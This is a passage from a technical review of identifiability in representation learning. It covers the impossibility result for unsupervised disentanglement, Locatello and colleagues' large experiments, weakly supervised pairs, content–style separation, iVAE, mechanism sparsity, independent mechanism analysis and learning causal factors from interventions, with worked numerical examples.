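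Gresele and colleagues also checked whether the independent causal mechanisms principle could supply the missing assumption. They examined an existing test of the principle, which requires the density of a cause to be unrelated to how steeply the effect changes with it, as in the X² example in the section on causal theory. A uniform cause always passes this test, and Darmois's construction can make all the components uniform, so an entangled code passes too. The group therefore places its own independence requirement on the mixing function.

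### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a method that would work for every mixing function and every distribution of independent factors, but a useful method need not be that general. A network of limited size may be unable to represent the rival mixing function, or training may find the true one more easily. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, accept that some models may naturally recover the true factors.

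Researchers call a built-in preference of this kind an *inductive bias*. The theorem implies that a learner needs an inductive bias that suits the data. Suppose a learner always chooses position and size over the rotated code because the decoder for position and size is simpler. If the same images came from a machine whose two controls set the rotated numbers, the learner would still choose position and size, and it would be wrong. For this reason, Locatello and colleagues conclude that a method needs assumptions about both the model and the data.

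The theorem also does not imply that a learned code will be badly mixed. A rotation by one degree satisfies both conditions and turns (1, 0) into (0.9998, 0.017), which is close enough for most purposes. But the rotation by 45 degrees fits the images equally well. Both codes keep all the information about the factors, because f is invertible.

The theorem applies to separate, unlabelled observations. In *Publications*, an annotated list of his papers, Hyvärinen describes the 1999 result as applying to data without temporal structure. Ordered video frames, pairs of related images or a few labels can provide information that separate, unlabelled images lack.

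### How much the choice of method matters

The theorem allows existing methods to succeed through their inductive biases, so Locatello and colleagues tested whether they do. In the 2020 version, they trained six methods: the β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and both versions of DIP-VAE. They ran each method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds per strength. The seed sets the random choices in training, such as the network's starting values. This gave 1,800 models per data set and 14,400 across all eight, compared with 12,600 across seven in the 2019 version.

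All models used the same convolutional network with ten latent dimensions. Four of the data sets were dSprites and three variants of it, which had random colours, noisy backgrounds or backgrounds cut from Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream*. The others were Cars3D, SmallNORB, Shapes3D and MPI3D, which contains photographs of a robot arm.

Each model received seven scores. The mutual information gap (MIG), DCI disentanglement, modularity and the interventional robustness score (IRS) were described earlier. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores use the classifier test from the section on scores. The SAP score compares the two dimensions that best predict each factor, much as MIG does.

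Regressions then measured how much of the variation in each score came from the method alone, and how much came from the method and penalty strength together. The rest came from the random seed. The table shows the published percentages, averaged over the seven scores.

| Data set | Method alone | Method and strength | Remainder (seed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNORB | 68% | 85% | 15% |
| Scream-dSprites | 62% | 78% | 22% |
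| MPI3D | 51% | 73% | 27% |
| dSprites | 41% | 65% | 35% |
| Color-dSprites | 39% | 67% | 33% |
| Cars3D | 31% | 47% | 53% |
| Noisy-dSprites | 28% | 41% | 59% |
| Shapes3D | 24% | 59% | 41% |
| Average | 43% | 64% | 36% |

Locatello and colleagues report that, on average, the method explains 37 per cent of the variation in scores, and the method and strength together explain 59 per cent. These averages match the 2019 version, which had seven data sets and six scores. Including the data added in 2020 raises both averages, partly because method and strength explain between 82 and 97 per cent of the variation in the IRS.

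Locatello and colleagues concluded that, on average, the penalty strength and the seed together mattered more than the method. No method was consistently the best. On Cars3D, a run with a lucky seed and a bad penalty strength often beat one with an unlucky seed and a good penalty strength. But some results differed greatly from the average, and on SmallNORB the method explained most of the variation. These shares of the variation also depend on which penalty strengths the researchers tried, which they chose in advance.

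We would expect this sensitivity to the seed if many codes fit the images equally well. It does not prove that the theorem is the reason, because training that gets stuck in poor solutions would produce similar sensitivity.

The study also provides little evidence of how much a better architecture could help. Every model used the same architecture, and the images were mostly synthetic, with independent, uniformly distributed factors.

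### Scores that disagree

A model that did well on one score did not always do well on another. On dSprites and its coloured and *Scream* variants, most scores were strongly correlated across models. Modularity was the clear exception, and the IRS was a partial one. The correlations were mild on the other data sets. MIG and DCI disentanglement were especially well correlated, as were the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores.

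Even disentanglement scores that usually agree can rank two models in opposite order. Locatello and colleagues show a FactorVAE and a DIP-VAE-I, both trained on Shapes3D, that look about equally disentangled in the images decoded as each latent dimension is changed in turn.

| | FactorVAE | DIP-VAE-I |
|---|---|---|
| MIG | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.77 | 0.94 |

The scores disagree partly because MIG and SAP reward compactness, which DCI disentanglement does not measure, and partly because they measure the relation between dimensions and factors differently. When Locatello and colleagues kept a scoring rule but changed that measurement, for example from mutual information to the behaviour of a trained predictor, the ranking of the models often changed. They recommend the DCI rule, ideally with both measurements.

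### Learning from fewer examples

The study also tested the claim that disentangled codes reduce the number of labelled examples a later task needs. The task was to predict the true factors from the code, using either logistic regression or gradient-boosted trees (many small decision trees combined). Locatello and colleagues measured

efficiency = accuracy with 100 labelled examples / accuracy with 10,000

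Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher efficiency. The main exception was Shapes3D with boosted trees, where models with high MIG or DCI disentanglement scores did better with 100 examples. On the dSprites variants, higher scores went with higher accuracy, but some of the scores may simply reflect how much information the code contains.

The ratio is an awkward measure, because a code that is equally useless with 100 and 10,000 examples gets a perfect 1. Some AnnealedVAE models scored well for roughly this reason. Locatello and colleagues also warn that their models did not reliably disentangle the factors, so the result is weak evidence about codes that do disentangle them.

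### Picking a good model without labels

Because luck affects the result so much, it would help to train many models and keep the best. Choosing the best with any of the seven disentanglement scores requires the true factors, which are missing in the very cases where unsupervised learning would be useful. Locatello and colleagues looked for substitutes that need no labels: the reconstruction error, the KL term, the full training objective and the total correlation. Some of these were correlated with the scores on some data sets, but no pattern was consistent across data sets.

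They also tried choosing the method and penalty strength on a labelled data set and then using that choice elsewhere. The next table shows how often this did at least as well as a model picked at random, with a new random seed each time.

| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 81.9% | 59.6% |
| Different score | 62.1% | 52.7% |

The only good result requires labels for the same data set. Settings transferred well from dSprites to its coloured variant, but those two data sets are very similar. Even with perfect settings, a researcher without labels could not tell which of the 50 seeds had worked.

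In *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) proposed a method for selecting models without labels, called Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking, which compares the codes of separately trained models in pairs. It relies on a finding by Rolínek and colleagues that the separate noise in each latent dimension makes a VAE favour particular axes. If those axes are the true factors, two successful runs should give the same code up to order and scale, whereas two failed runs may mix the factors differently. Across 5,400 models from six classes, Duan and colleagues report results comparable to selection with labels.

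This is the best evidence here that inductive biases do much to determine which factors models find in practice, since the comparison can only succeed if training tends towards the right axes. But agreement between runs measures how consistent a bias is, and a consistent bias can be wrong. When Träuble and colleagues trained models on strongly correlated sizes and viewing angles, the codes typically mixed the two factors along the same two lines. Such runs would probably agree with one another and so rank highly.

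In 2020, Locatello and colleagues thought the ranking method might help to find stable settings, but they still called unsupervised model selection an unsolved problem. *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (2022) also called it open, and proposed another label-free method whose rankings correlate well with performance on later tasks. Such rankings are useful for those tasks, but they do not establish that the top-ranked model has separated the factors, because an entangled code can contain just as much information. The theorem implies that any label-free ranking depends on assumptions that some data sets will violate.

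### A few labels

Labels can show which code to choose because the codes represent the labelled factors differently. For example, the two squares in the proof have the same size. A person who knows this can reject the rotated code, in which both numbers change, and keep the code in which one number stays at 5.

Very few labels may be enough. In his doctoral thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), Locatello reports that labels for roughly 0.01 to 0.5 per cent of the images were enough to train and identify disentangled models on seven data sets, even when the labels were imprecise. For a million images, that would be 100 to 5,000 labels.

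With so few labels, the scores become noisy. In the 2020 study, scores computed from 10,000 examples barely changed between repeated calculations, while scores from 100 examples were clearly less stable. The FactorVAE score and the IRS were the most stable. A small labelled set may therefore be enough to discard bad models but not to rank good ones reliably.

People also have to know what the factors are before they can label them. That is easy for images of squares and robot arms, but Locatello and colleagues expect it to be much harder for data that people can't interpret as readily.

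## Recovering factors from paired data, context and restricted decoders

A second image of the same scene, a record of when or where each image was taken, or a restriction on how the factors may produce the image can help recover the factors without anyone labelling them. Each rules out some, but often not all, of the rival codes that fit unlabelled images equally well.

### Pairs of images that share some factors

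Between two video frames, a robot arm usually changes some of its joint angles and keeps the others. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, proved that such pairs can identify the factors even if nobody records which ones changed. They assume that each pair arises as follows:

1. Nature draws d independent factors z and produces the first image, x₁ = g(z).
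2. It picks a random set S of d − k factors to keep.
3. It draws new values for the other k factors and produces the second image with the same function g.

Paired examples, like labels, can rule out an alternative code. The two squares in the impossibility proof differ only in position, but both numbers in the rotated code change between them. If the squares are given as a pair, and only one factor changes in each pair, a learner can reject the rotated code without labels showing that the squares are the same size.

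The theorem requires continuous factors, a smooth and invertible g with a smooth inverse, and a known, constant k. For every factor, there must also be a positive probability that two independently drawn sets S of unchanged factors have exactly that factor in common. Any model that meets these conditions and reproduces the distribution of pairs recovers the factors up to permutation and element-wise transformation.

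The proof starts with pairs that all keep the same set S of factors fixed. A valid code must have d − k numbers that agree within every pair and k numbers that differ. A number that must agree within every pair cannot depend on a factor outside S, because it would then change whenever that factor did. The numbers in the code therefore split into two groups, one for the kept factors and one for the changed factors, but the code may still mix factors within each group.

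Using pairs that share different sets of factors removes this remaining mixing. Suppose the square also varies in brightness and each pair changes one factor. Some pairs keep position and size, which separates those two factors from brightness. Others keep size and brightness, which separates those two from position. Only size belongs to both groups, so it must have its own dimension. If every pair kept position and changed the other two factors, size and brightness could remain mixed.

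### The Ada-GVAE

The same paper turns the theorem into a training method, the *adaptive group VAE* (Ada-GVAE), which does not need to know k. For each pair of images, it works as follows:

1. Encode both images, which gives a mean and a variance for each latent dimension.
2. For each dimension i, calculate the KL divergence δ_i between the two images' distributions.
3. Set a threshold halfway between the largest and the smallest divergence, τ = ½(max δ_i + min δ_i). Treat every dimension with δ_i < τ as shared.
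4. In the shared dimensions, replace both distributions by one with the average mean and the average variance.
5. Draw a code for each image, decode both codes, and update the networks with the β-VAE objective summed over the two images.

The next table shows these steps for one pair and two encoders. On a standardised scale, both squares have size 0.20, but the position changes from −0.50 to 1.00. One encoder stores position and size separately, and the other rotates them by 30 degrees. The encoder noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, and each decoder exactly reverses its encoder.

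| | Separate code | Rotated code |
|---|---|---|
| Mean code, first image | (−0.50, 0.20) | (−0.53, −0.08) |
| Mean code, second image | (1.00, 0.20) | (0.77, 0.67) |
| Divergence in each dimension | 28.1 and 0 | 21.1 and 7.0 |
| Threshold | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Shared dimension | second | second |
| First image after averaging and decoding (position, size) | (−0.50, 0.20) | (−0.31, 0.52) |
| Second image after averaging and decoding (position, size) | (1.00, 0.20) | (0.81, −0.12) |

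Averaging doesn't harm the separate code, but in the rotated code it erases a real difference between the two squares, so the decoder draws one too large and the other too small. Training to reduce this reconstruction error moves the encoder towards the separate code.

The threshold is a heuristic. Locatello and colleagues write that it always finds the right number of changed factors once the encoder is disentangled, but it misses a small change that occurs beside a large one. If brightness also changed in the example, by 0.5, its divergence would be only 3.1, and the method would average brightness as if it were shared. With equal noise and at least one unchanged factor, the method wrongly averages any changed factor whose code moves less than about 71 per cent as far as the one that moves most.

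Even so, the method worked well in a large experiment. Locatello and colleagues trained 6,000 models on pairs from five data sets and compared them with 9,000 models trained on single images. The table shows median scores, in per cent, when the number of changed factors varied at random between pairs. Each score is compared with the highest median among the six unsupervised methods.

| Data set | DCI disentanglement, best unsupervised | DCI disentanglement, Ada-GVAE | MIG, best unsupervised | MIG, Ada-GVAE |
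|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 30.4 | 47.9 | 18.0 | 26.6 |
| SmallNORB | 32.7 | 33.8 | 24.1 | 25.6 |
| Cars3D | 27.8 | 54.0 | 12.0 | 15.0 |
| Shapes3D | 70.9 | 94.6 | 35.9 | 56.2 |
| MPI3D | 28.7 | 40.1 | 28.6 | 28.4 |

The gains were large on Shapes3D, the only dataset where disentanglement was nearly complete, and negligible on SmallNORB. On MPI3D, DCI disentanglement improved but the mutual information gap did not.

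Pairs also helped with model selection, for which there was no reliable method with single images. Models that reconstructed the averaged pairs well tended to have high disentanglement scores, so a researcher could use reconstruction quality to choose a model without labels. The best models usually had β = 1, the ordinary VAE weight, which suggests that training on pairs largely removed the need for the heavy penalty used in a β-VAE.

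Scores were highest when one factor changed per pair and fell as more factors changed. Telling the model which factor had changed generally helped when no other factor had. When others had changed too, this incomplete information clearly hurt the group VAE, the older method that relied on it. The experiment favoured the theory in one respect, because the researchers built the pairs by redrawing independent factors. In real video, several factors may change together, and a moving object may never keep its position while something else changes.

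### Content and style

Many image models already learn from pairs that software creates by cropping a photograph or distorting its colours. An encoder learns to give the two versions similar codes. Researchers call these alterations *data augmentation*, and learning from such pairs without human labels is a form of *self-supervised learning*. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) examines which factors the encoder recovers.

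They divide the factors into two parts, z = (c, s). The *content* c is the same in both versions of every image, while any part of the *style* s may change. If the program only alters the brightness of the white square, position and size are content and brightness is style. The encoder e should minimise

E‖e(x) − e(x̃)‖² − H(e(x))

where x̃ is the altered version of x. The first term makes the two codes agree. An encoder could achieve perfect agreement by giving every image the same code, so the second term rewards a high entropy H, which means that the codes should spread out as evenly as possible. The code has n_c numbers between 0 and 1, where n_c is the number of content factors.

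The theorem states that such an encoder *block-identifies* the content:

e(x) = h(c), for some invertible function h

The code contains all the information about the content and none that comes only from the style if three conditions hold. The mixing function must be smooth and invertible, nearly every combination of factors must have positive probability density, and every style factor must have a chance to change, though not necessarily by itself.

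The proof is by contradiction. If the code depended on brightness for some squares, altering their brightness would change the code. Such alterations occur with positive probability, so the two codes could not always agree. Once the code depends only on content, the entropy term ensures that it keeps all of the content.

This argument does not separate one content factor from another. Position and size stay the same within every pair, and so do their sum and difference. A code using either set of values achieves perfect agreement, and suitable rescaling can spread either code evenly. The pairs used by Locatello and colleagues separate individual factors because the set of unchanged factors varies from pair to pair. Here that set always includes every content factor, so the pairs provide no information about how to separate them.

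The argument also does not require independent factors. If larger squares are usually brighter, a method that rewards independence might choose a mixture of size and brightness. But if the code contains size plus a tenth of the brightness, raising one square's brightness by 1 changes the code by 0.1, whatever the correlation between size and brightness across the data set. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore allow content factors to depend on one another and content to influence style. In causal terms, an augmentation is a soft intervention on the style that leaves the content and all the noise values unchanged.

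They tested this on artificial data with five content and five style factors. When the factors were independent and all the style factors changed, a regression on the learned code explained essentially all the variation in content (R² = 1.00) and little in style (0.07). When the factors were dependent and content influenced style, the figures were 0.99 for content and 0.80 for style. A perfect record of the content would predict much of the style in this case, so the 0.80 does not mean that the encoder failed.

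The theory predicted the results of real augmentations less reliably. Von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered images of seven kinds of object under a coloured spotlight and trained encoders with SimCLR, a common self-supervised method whose objective approaches their own objective when it compares each image with many others. The table shows how well the codes predicted some of the factors, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly), although guessing the class of object would score about 0.14.

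| How the two views differ | Class | Object position | Spotlight position | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| New hues set in the renderer | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.00 |

None of these changes alters the object's class, so according to the theorem the content should always include class. But with crops alone, the encoder recorded the background hue and did not encode the class. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that augmentations add kinds of variation absent from the rendered scenes, such as new combinations of colours, and that the encoder can store the constant parts of that variation instead of the class. Changing the hues in the renderer avoided the problem.

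They conclude that crops and colour distortion together leave class as the only content variable. Their own results do not support this, because the code still predicts the spotlight's position with a score of 0.93, and that position is independent of class in the data set.

What counts as content therefore depends on which alterations somebody chooses. Von Kügelgen and colleagues advise particular care with this choice in medical imaging. If the code is shorter than the content, the encoder stores a mixture of the content factors, and if it is longer, the extra numbers store style.

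### Factors that vary with a known context

Sometimes each observation comes with a record of its context, such as a class label or the time. Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues used this in the *identifiable VAE* (iVAE), which they proposed in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*. An ordinary VAE has one prior for all images, whereas the prior of the iVAE depends on the context u:

p(z|u) = Π_i p(z_i|u)

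The factors must be independent within each context, but they can be dependent over the whole data set. For example, if position and size both tend to have larger values in the afternoon, they are correlated over the day even if they are independent at any given hour.

The theorem assumes that the density of each factor has a particular form (an *exponential family*). In the simplest case this is

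p(z_i|u) = Q_i(z_i) exp(T_i(z_i) λ_i(u)) / Z_i(u)

Only λ_i and the normalising constant Z_i depend on the context. For a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance v, T_i(z_i) = z_i² and λ_i = −1/(2v).

Comparing two contexts shows why this helps. The density of an image depends on the density of its factors and on how much g stretches or compresses the space around them. The stretching is the same in every context, so it cancels when we subtract one log density from another. Without noise in the images, this gives

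log p(x|u) − log p(x|u₀) = Σ_i T_i(z_i) (λ_i(u) − λ_i(u₀)) + constant

The left side involves only images and contexts, so every model that fits the data must give the same value for it. Each additional context adds another such equation. With d factors and one function T_i for each, d + 1 contexts give d equations, which is enough if the changes in λ are linearly independent. With r functions per factor, dr + 1 contexts are needed, so two factors whose means and variances both change need five.

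In the next table, position and size are Gaussian with mean 0, and their variances change between three contexts in two different ways.

| | Variances change separately | Variances change together |
|---|---|---|
| Context 1: variance of position, size | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Context 2 | ½, 1 | ½, ½ |
| Context 3 | 1, ½ | ¼, ¼ |
| Context 2 minus context 1 | −½ position² | −½ (position² + size²) |
| Context 3 minus context 1 | −½ size² | −1½ (position² + size²) |

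The last two rows leave out the constants. If the variances change separately, the two differences contain separate information about position and size. If they change together, both differences contain only position² + size². Rotating the two factors doesn't change this sum, so three contexts are no better than one.

Under these conditions, the learned values T_i(z_i) match the true ones up to an invertible affine map, which can still mix the factors. Further conditions remove the mixing and leave only permutation and element-wise transformation. When each factor has only one function T_i, it is enough for T_i to both rise and fall, as z_i² does, and for the mixing function to be smooth.

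If the factors are Gaussian and only their means change, no number of contexts removes the mixing. For example, suppose both variances are always 1 and the means are (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3) in three contexts. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees rotates the means too, but the factors remain independent with variance 1 in every context, so the rotated model fits the data equally well.

Khemakhem and colleagues tested the iVAE on artificial time series with five factors and 40 segments of 1,000 observations each, using the segment as the context. The iVAE reached a mean correlation coefficient above 0.95, whereas an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE failed to recover the factors. The data were designed to meet the theorem's assumptions, so the experiment is a fair test of the theorem but not of those assumptions. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed that the theorem also covered discrete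 observations, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof.

### Sparse connections

A context can also help by affecting only some of the factors. Sébastien Lachapelle and colleagues proposed this idea, *mechanism sparsity*, in 2021. They consider factors that change over time and may depend on their earlier values and on observed actions. The model learns a graph of these dependencies together with the code, and training penalises every connection in the graph.

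Suppose one button moves the white square and another enlarges it. With a code of position and size, the graph needs two connections, one from each button. With a code of their sum and difference, each button changes both numbers, so the graph needs four. The penalty is therefore lower for the first code. If each button both moves and enlarges the square, by different amounts, the penalty is the same for both codes, because position and size also need four connections.

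The theorem therefore needs a condition on the true graph as well as enough variation in how the factors respond. The condition resembles the one for pairs. Each factor must be the only one that certain actions or earlier factors all affect, or its own effects must distinguish it from the other factors. If two factors always have the same causes and the same effects, sparsity cannot separate them. This sparsity assumption concerns how few connections exist, whereas the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis concerns how few mechanisms change between data sets.

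### Independent mechanism analysis

All the methods so far need more than a collection of single images. Gresele and colleagues instead restrict the mixing function. They start from the example of recording several speakers at a party. The speakers choose where to stand without regard to one another or to the microphones, so the ways their voices affect the recording should be unrelated.

*Independent mechanism analysis* (IMA) makes this precise using the *Jacobian* of g, the matrix of its partial derivatives. Its column ∂g/∂z_i is the direction in which the observation moves when factor i changes slightly. IMA requires these columns to be orthogonal (at right angles) for every value of the factors. One reason to expect this is that independently chosen random directions are nearly orthogonal in a high-dimensional space.

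The columns form the edges of a small box. Its volume, |det J|, equals the product of the edge lengths only if all the edges meet at right angles, and is smaller otherwise. The *IMA contrast* measures the gap, averaged over the factors:

C = E[Σ_i log ‖∂g/∂z_i‖ − log |det J|]

It is zero if the columns are orthogonal and positive otherwise. Reordering the factors or rescaling each one separately does not change it. *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) emphasises this property because no method could resolve differences in order or scale.

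Suppose an observation has two numbers, the first equal to three times the position and the second equal to the size. The columns are (3, 0) and (0, 1). Their lengths multiply to 3 and the determinant is 3, so C = 0. If we rotate the factors by 45 degrees, each new column has length √5. The lengths multiply to 5 while the determinant is still 3, so the contrast C is log(5/3), or about 0.51, which rules out the rotated code. If position and size affected the observation equally strongly, the rotated columns would still be orthogonal and C would stay at 0. The separate noise in a VAE also favours perpendicular directions, so it can't detect the rotation in that case either.

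Gresele and colleagues prove that the contrast excludes two families of rival codes:

- Codes from Darmois's construction, which replaces each observed variable by its percentile given the earlier ones, always have a positive contrast if at least two of the observed variables are dependent.
- The rotated codes from the impossibility proof have a positive contrast if the true mixing function preserves angles and the rotation mixes at least one non-Gaussian factor with others.

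*Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2023) considers rotating the factors and then applying Darmois's construction. If the mixing function preserves angles, the result can satisfy IMA only if the rotated factors are independent. A rotation that mixes non-Gaussian factors makes them dependent.

These results do not show that IMA identifies the factors in general, because other rivals may exist. Gresele and colleagues mention one. If a point in the plane has independent, zero-mean Gaussian coordinates x and y with equal variance, its distance r from the origin and its angle are also independent. The Jacobian of the map from distance and angle to x and y has orthogonal columns, with lengths 1 and r. The Jacobian of the identity map on x and y also has orthogonal columns. Both codes therefore have independent factors and zero contrast, so neither independence nor IMA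 distinguishes them.

The contrast was still useful in experiments. For 1,000 random mixing functions in two dimensions, every code that a network learned from Darmois's construction had a contrast clearly above zero. Gresele and colleagues also subtracted the contrast, with a weight of 0.5 or 1, from the usual likelihood objective and trained 50 models for each setting with five and seven factors. Most models fitted the data well with or without the extra term, but those with it recovered the factors better. The true mixing functions in this test preserved angles and had as many outputs as factors, so they were much simpler than the function that turns a scene into pixels.

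### What each assumption recovers

| Information or restriction | Main assumptions | What is recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Single images only | independent factors | no unique code; entangled codes fit equally well |
| Pairs with a varying set of shared factors | independent factors, known number of changes, each factor singled out by the shared sets | each factor, up to permutation and element-wise transformation |
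| Pairs with fixed content | every style factor can change; dependence allowed | the content as a block, up to an invertible function |
| Observed context | factors independent within each context, at least dr + 1 sufficiently different contexts | the values T_i(z_i), up to an affine map |
| Observed context, with further conditions | as above, but not Gaussian factors with only their means changing | each factor, up to permutation and element-wise transformation |
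| Sparse connections over time or from actions | enough variation, and a graph that singles out each factor | each factor, up to permutation and element-wise transformation |
| Orthogonal Jacobian columns | independent factors | no general guarantee; excludes two known families of rivals |

The guarantees in the table also assume that the data came from the stated kind of process. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) separates two claims that such theorems often combine. *Statistical identifiability* means that any two models that fit equally well have matching codes. *Structural identifiability* means that the codes match the true factors, which requires the true process to belong to the model's family. The paper notes that statistical identifiability generally implies structural identifiability in linear independent component analysis. The difference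 matters for real images because, if the data violate the assumptions, two training runs can agree on a code that mixes the factors.

Exact identifiability is also unrealistic for neural networks, which are trained on limited data and never fit it perfectly. *Near-identifiability* is a weaker property that allows the codes to differ by up to a stated error. The one-degree rotation from the previous section can count as correct under this standard, but the 45-degree one cannot.

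A small error in the fit can still produce a large error in the code. In the example with three contexts, suppose a model's estimate of the first difference between log densities is off by 0.01. If the variances change separately, the error in position² is 0.02. If they change almost together, with ¼ for position and 0.26 for size in the third context, the two equations are barely independent. The exact theorem still applies, but solving the equations turns the same 0.01 error into errors of almost 0.4 in both position² and size².

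## Recovering factors from interventions

Most guarantees in the previous section assume that the factors are independent, at least within each context. They do not cover pairs in which one factor causes the other, such as altitude and temperature, or the position and apparent size of a tile on the conveyor belt. Since 2022, several groups have proved that a learner can recover such factors from data gathered while someone changes one factor at a time. The same data can also reveal the causal graph, which records the direct causes of each factor. Unlike paired images, these data do not have to show the same object before and after a change.

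### Kinds of intervention

Let Z₁ be the position of a tile on the belt, Z₂ its apparent size and U₂ the size of the tile itself. In suitable units, the undisturbed rule for apparent size is Z₂ := Z₁ + U₂. Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*, classify interventions by what happens to a factor's dependence on its causes:

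- A *hard* intervention, or do-intervention, fixes the factor at a constant, as in Z₂ := 5.
- A *perfect* intervention cuts the factor off from its causes but lets it vary at random, as in Z₂ := U₂.
- A *soft* intervention changes the dependence without necessarily removing it, as in Z₂ := 0.5Z₁ + U₂.

Some researchers reserve the word *imperfect* for soft interventions that keep all the original causes, but others use it for any intervention that is not perfect.

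The factor that an intervention changes is its *target*. If the targets are unknown, the learner receives one set of images generated without interventions and several sets generated with them, but no labels identifying the factor changed in each.

### Position causes apparent size

Suppose that position and tile size each follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1:

Z₁ := U₁
Z₂ := Z₁ + U₂

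The learner has three data sets. The first is the baseline, which comes from these equations. The second comes from turning the camera so that the belt no longer approaches it, which replaces the rule for apparent size with Z₂ := U₂. The third comes from spreading the tiles twice as widely along the belt, so that Z₁ := 2U₁. Both changes are perfect interventions. The change to position counts as one because position has no causes to begin with.

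Turning the camera does not change the distribution of positions, because an effect does not change its cause. So a code that stores position and apparent size separately changes in only one dimension, while a code that mixes them usually changes in both. The next table gives the variances and covariance of the two numbers in each code.

| Code | Baseline | Camera turned | Tiles spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
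| Z₁, Z₂ (the true factors) | 1, 2; 1 | 1, 1; 0 | 4, 5; 4 |
| Z₁ + Z₂, Z₁ − Z₂ | 5, 1; −1 | 2, 2; 0 | 17, 1; −1 |
| Z₁, Z₂ − Z₁ | 1, 1; 0 | 1, 2; −1 | 4, 1; 0 |
| (2Z₂ − Z₁)/√5, (2Z₁ + Z₂)/√5 | 1, 2; 1 | 1, 1; 0 | 1.6, 7.4; 2.8 |

Turning the camera changes the variances of both numbers in the sum-and-difference code. Intervening on only one number could also change both variances if that number caused the other, but the slope for predicting the effect from the cause would stay the same. Here the slope for predicting the difference from the sum goes from −0.2 to 0, and the slope for predicting the sum from the difference goes from −1 to 0. No intervention on just one of the numbers explains both changes, so the learner can reject this code.

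The code (Z₁, Z₂ − Z₁), which stores the position and the size of the tile itself, is harder to exclude. Its two numbers are independent both in the baseline and after somebody spreads out the tiles, so from those two data sets alone, a learner could conclude that neither factor influences the other. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) gives a numerical example of this problem. Two models, one with a causal arrow between the factors and one without, both give two observed variables variances of 20 and 13 and a covariance of −16. After an intervention on the cause, both models give variances of 8 and 6.25 and a covariance of −7.

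Turning the camera is not a perfect intervention on the tile-size dimension, because it makes that dimension correlate with position. A perfect intervention would have made the two independent.

The last code in the table fits perfectly if the learner has only the baseline and the images from the turned camera. Its variances and covariances match those of the true factors in both data sets, and since everything is Gaussian, so do its full distributions. Spreading out the tiles rules it out. If its first number were the cause, the slope for predicting the other number would stay at 1, but it rises to 1.75. Each intervention rules out a wrong code that the other does not. With all three data sets, the only codes that fit in this model are the true factors and rescaled versions of them.

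### From variances to images

A learner that sees images cannot calculate these variances without already having a code. Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, instead compare how probable the same image is in two data sets. As with the contexts in the previous section, the effect of the mixing function cancels. For the conveyor belt,

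log p(x | tiles spread out) − log p(x | baseline) = ⅜ Z₁² + constant
log p(x | camera turned) − log p(x | baseline) = ½ Z₁² − Z₁Z₂

Every model that fits the data must again agree on the left sides of these equations. The upper equation contains only position, so it determines position up to its sign. The learner can also tell that the target of this intervention has no causes, because the upper equation involves only one factor, whereas the lower equation, whose target has a cause, involves two.

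The same pattern holds for longer chains of causes. If the factors follow linear equations with Gaussian noise, intervening on a factor without causes produces a difference that depends on one direction in the latent space, and intervening on any other single factor produces one that depends on at most two. Buchholz and colleagues start with the factors that have no causes and work down the graph, which recovers the code up to an invertible linear map. An extension of Squires and colleagues' result then removes the remaining mixture.

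### Four theorems

Squires and colleagues assume that the factors are related by linear equations and that the mixing function is linear. They prove that one perfect intervention on each factor is enough to recover the factors and the graph. They also prove that, in the worst case, every factor needs an intervention, because if one has none, some models have alternatives that fit equally well. Buchholz and colleagues keep the linear equations, add Gaussian noise, and allow any smooth mixing function that maps different factor values to different images.

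Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, assume nothing about the graph or the shape of the factors' distribution, but require the mixing function to be a polynomial. Suppose there is one factor z and the mixing function has degree two. The learned decoder is also a polynomial of degree two, so both the learned code ĉ and its square must be polynomials of degree at most two in z. If ĉ had degree two, ĉ² would have degree four, so ĉ must have the form az + b. With several factors, the same argument shows that the learned code is an affine function of the factors.

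A do-intervention identifies a factor by holding it fixed. Suppose the tiles stay at position 20 while their apparent size varies. The learner searches for a dimension that stays constant across all these images. Position plus a tenth of the size changes whenever the size does. The only combinations that stay constant are position itself and rescaled or shifted versions of it. The search doesn't require knowing which factor was fixed or at what value.

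This argument can fail if the mixing function is not a polynomial. In that case, Ahuja and colleagues need data sets that fix the same factor at many different values, and they prove only approximate recovery. Buchholz and colleagues also had to exclude do-interventions from their theorem, although these are the most drastic kind of intervention.

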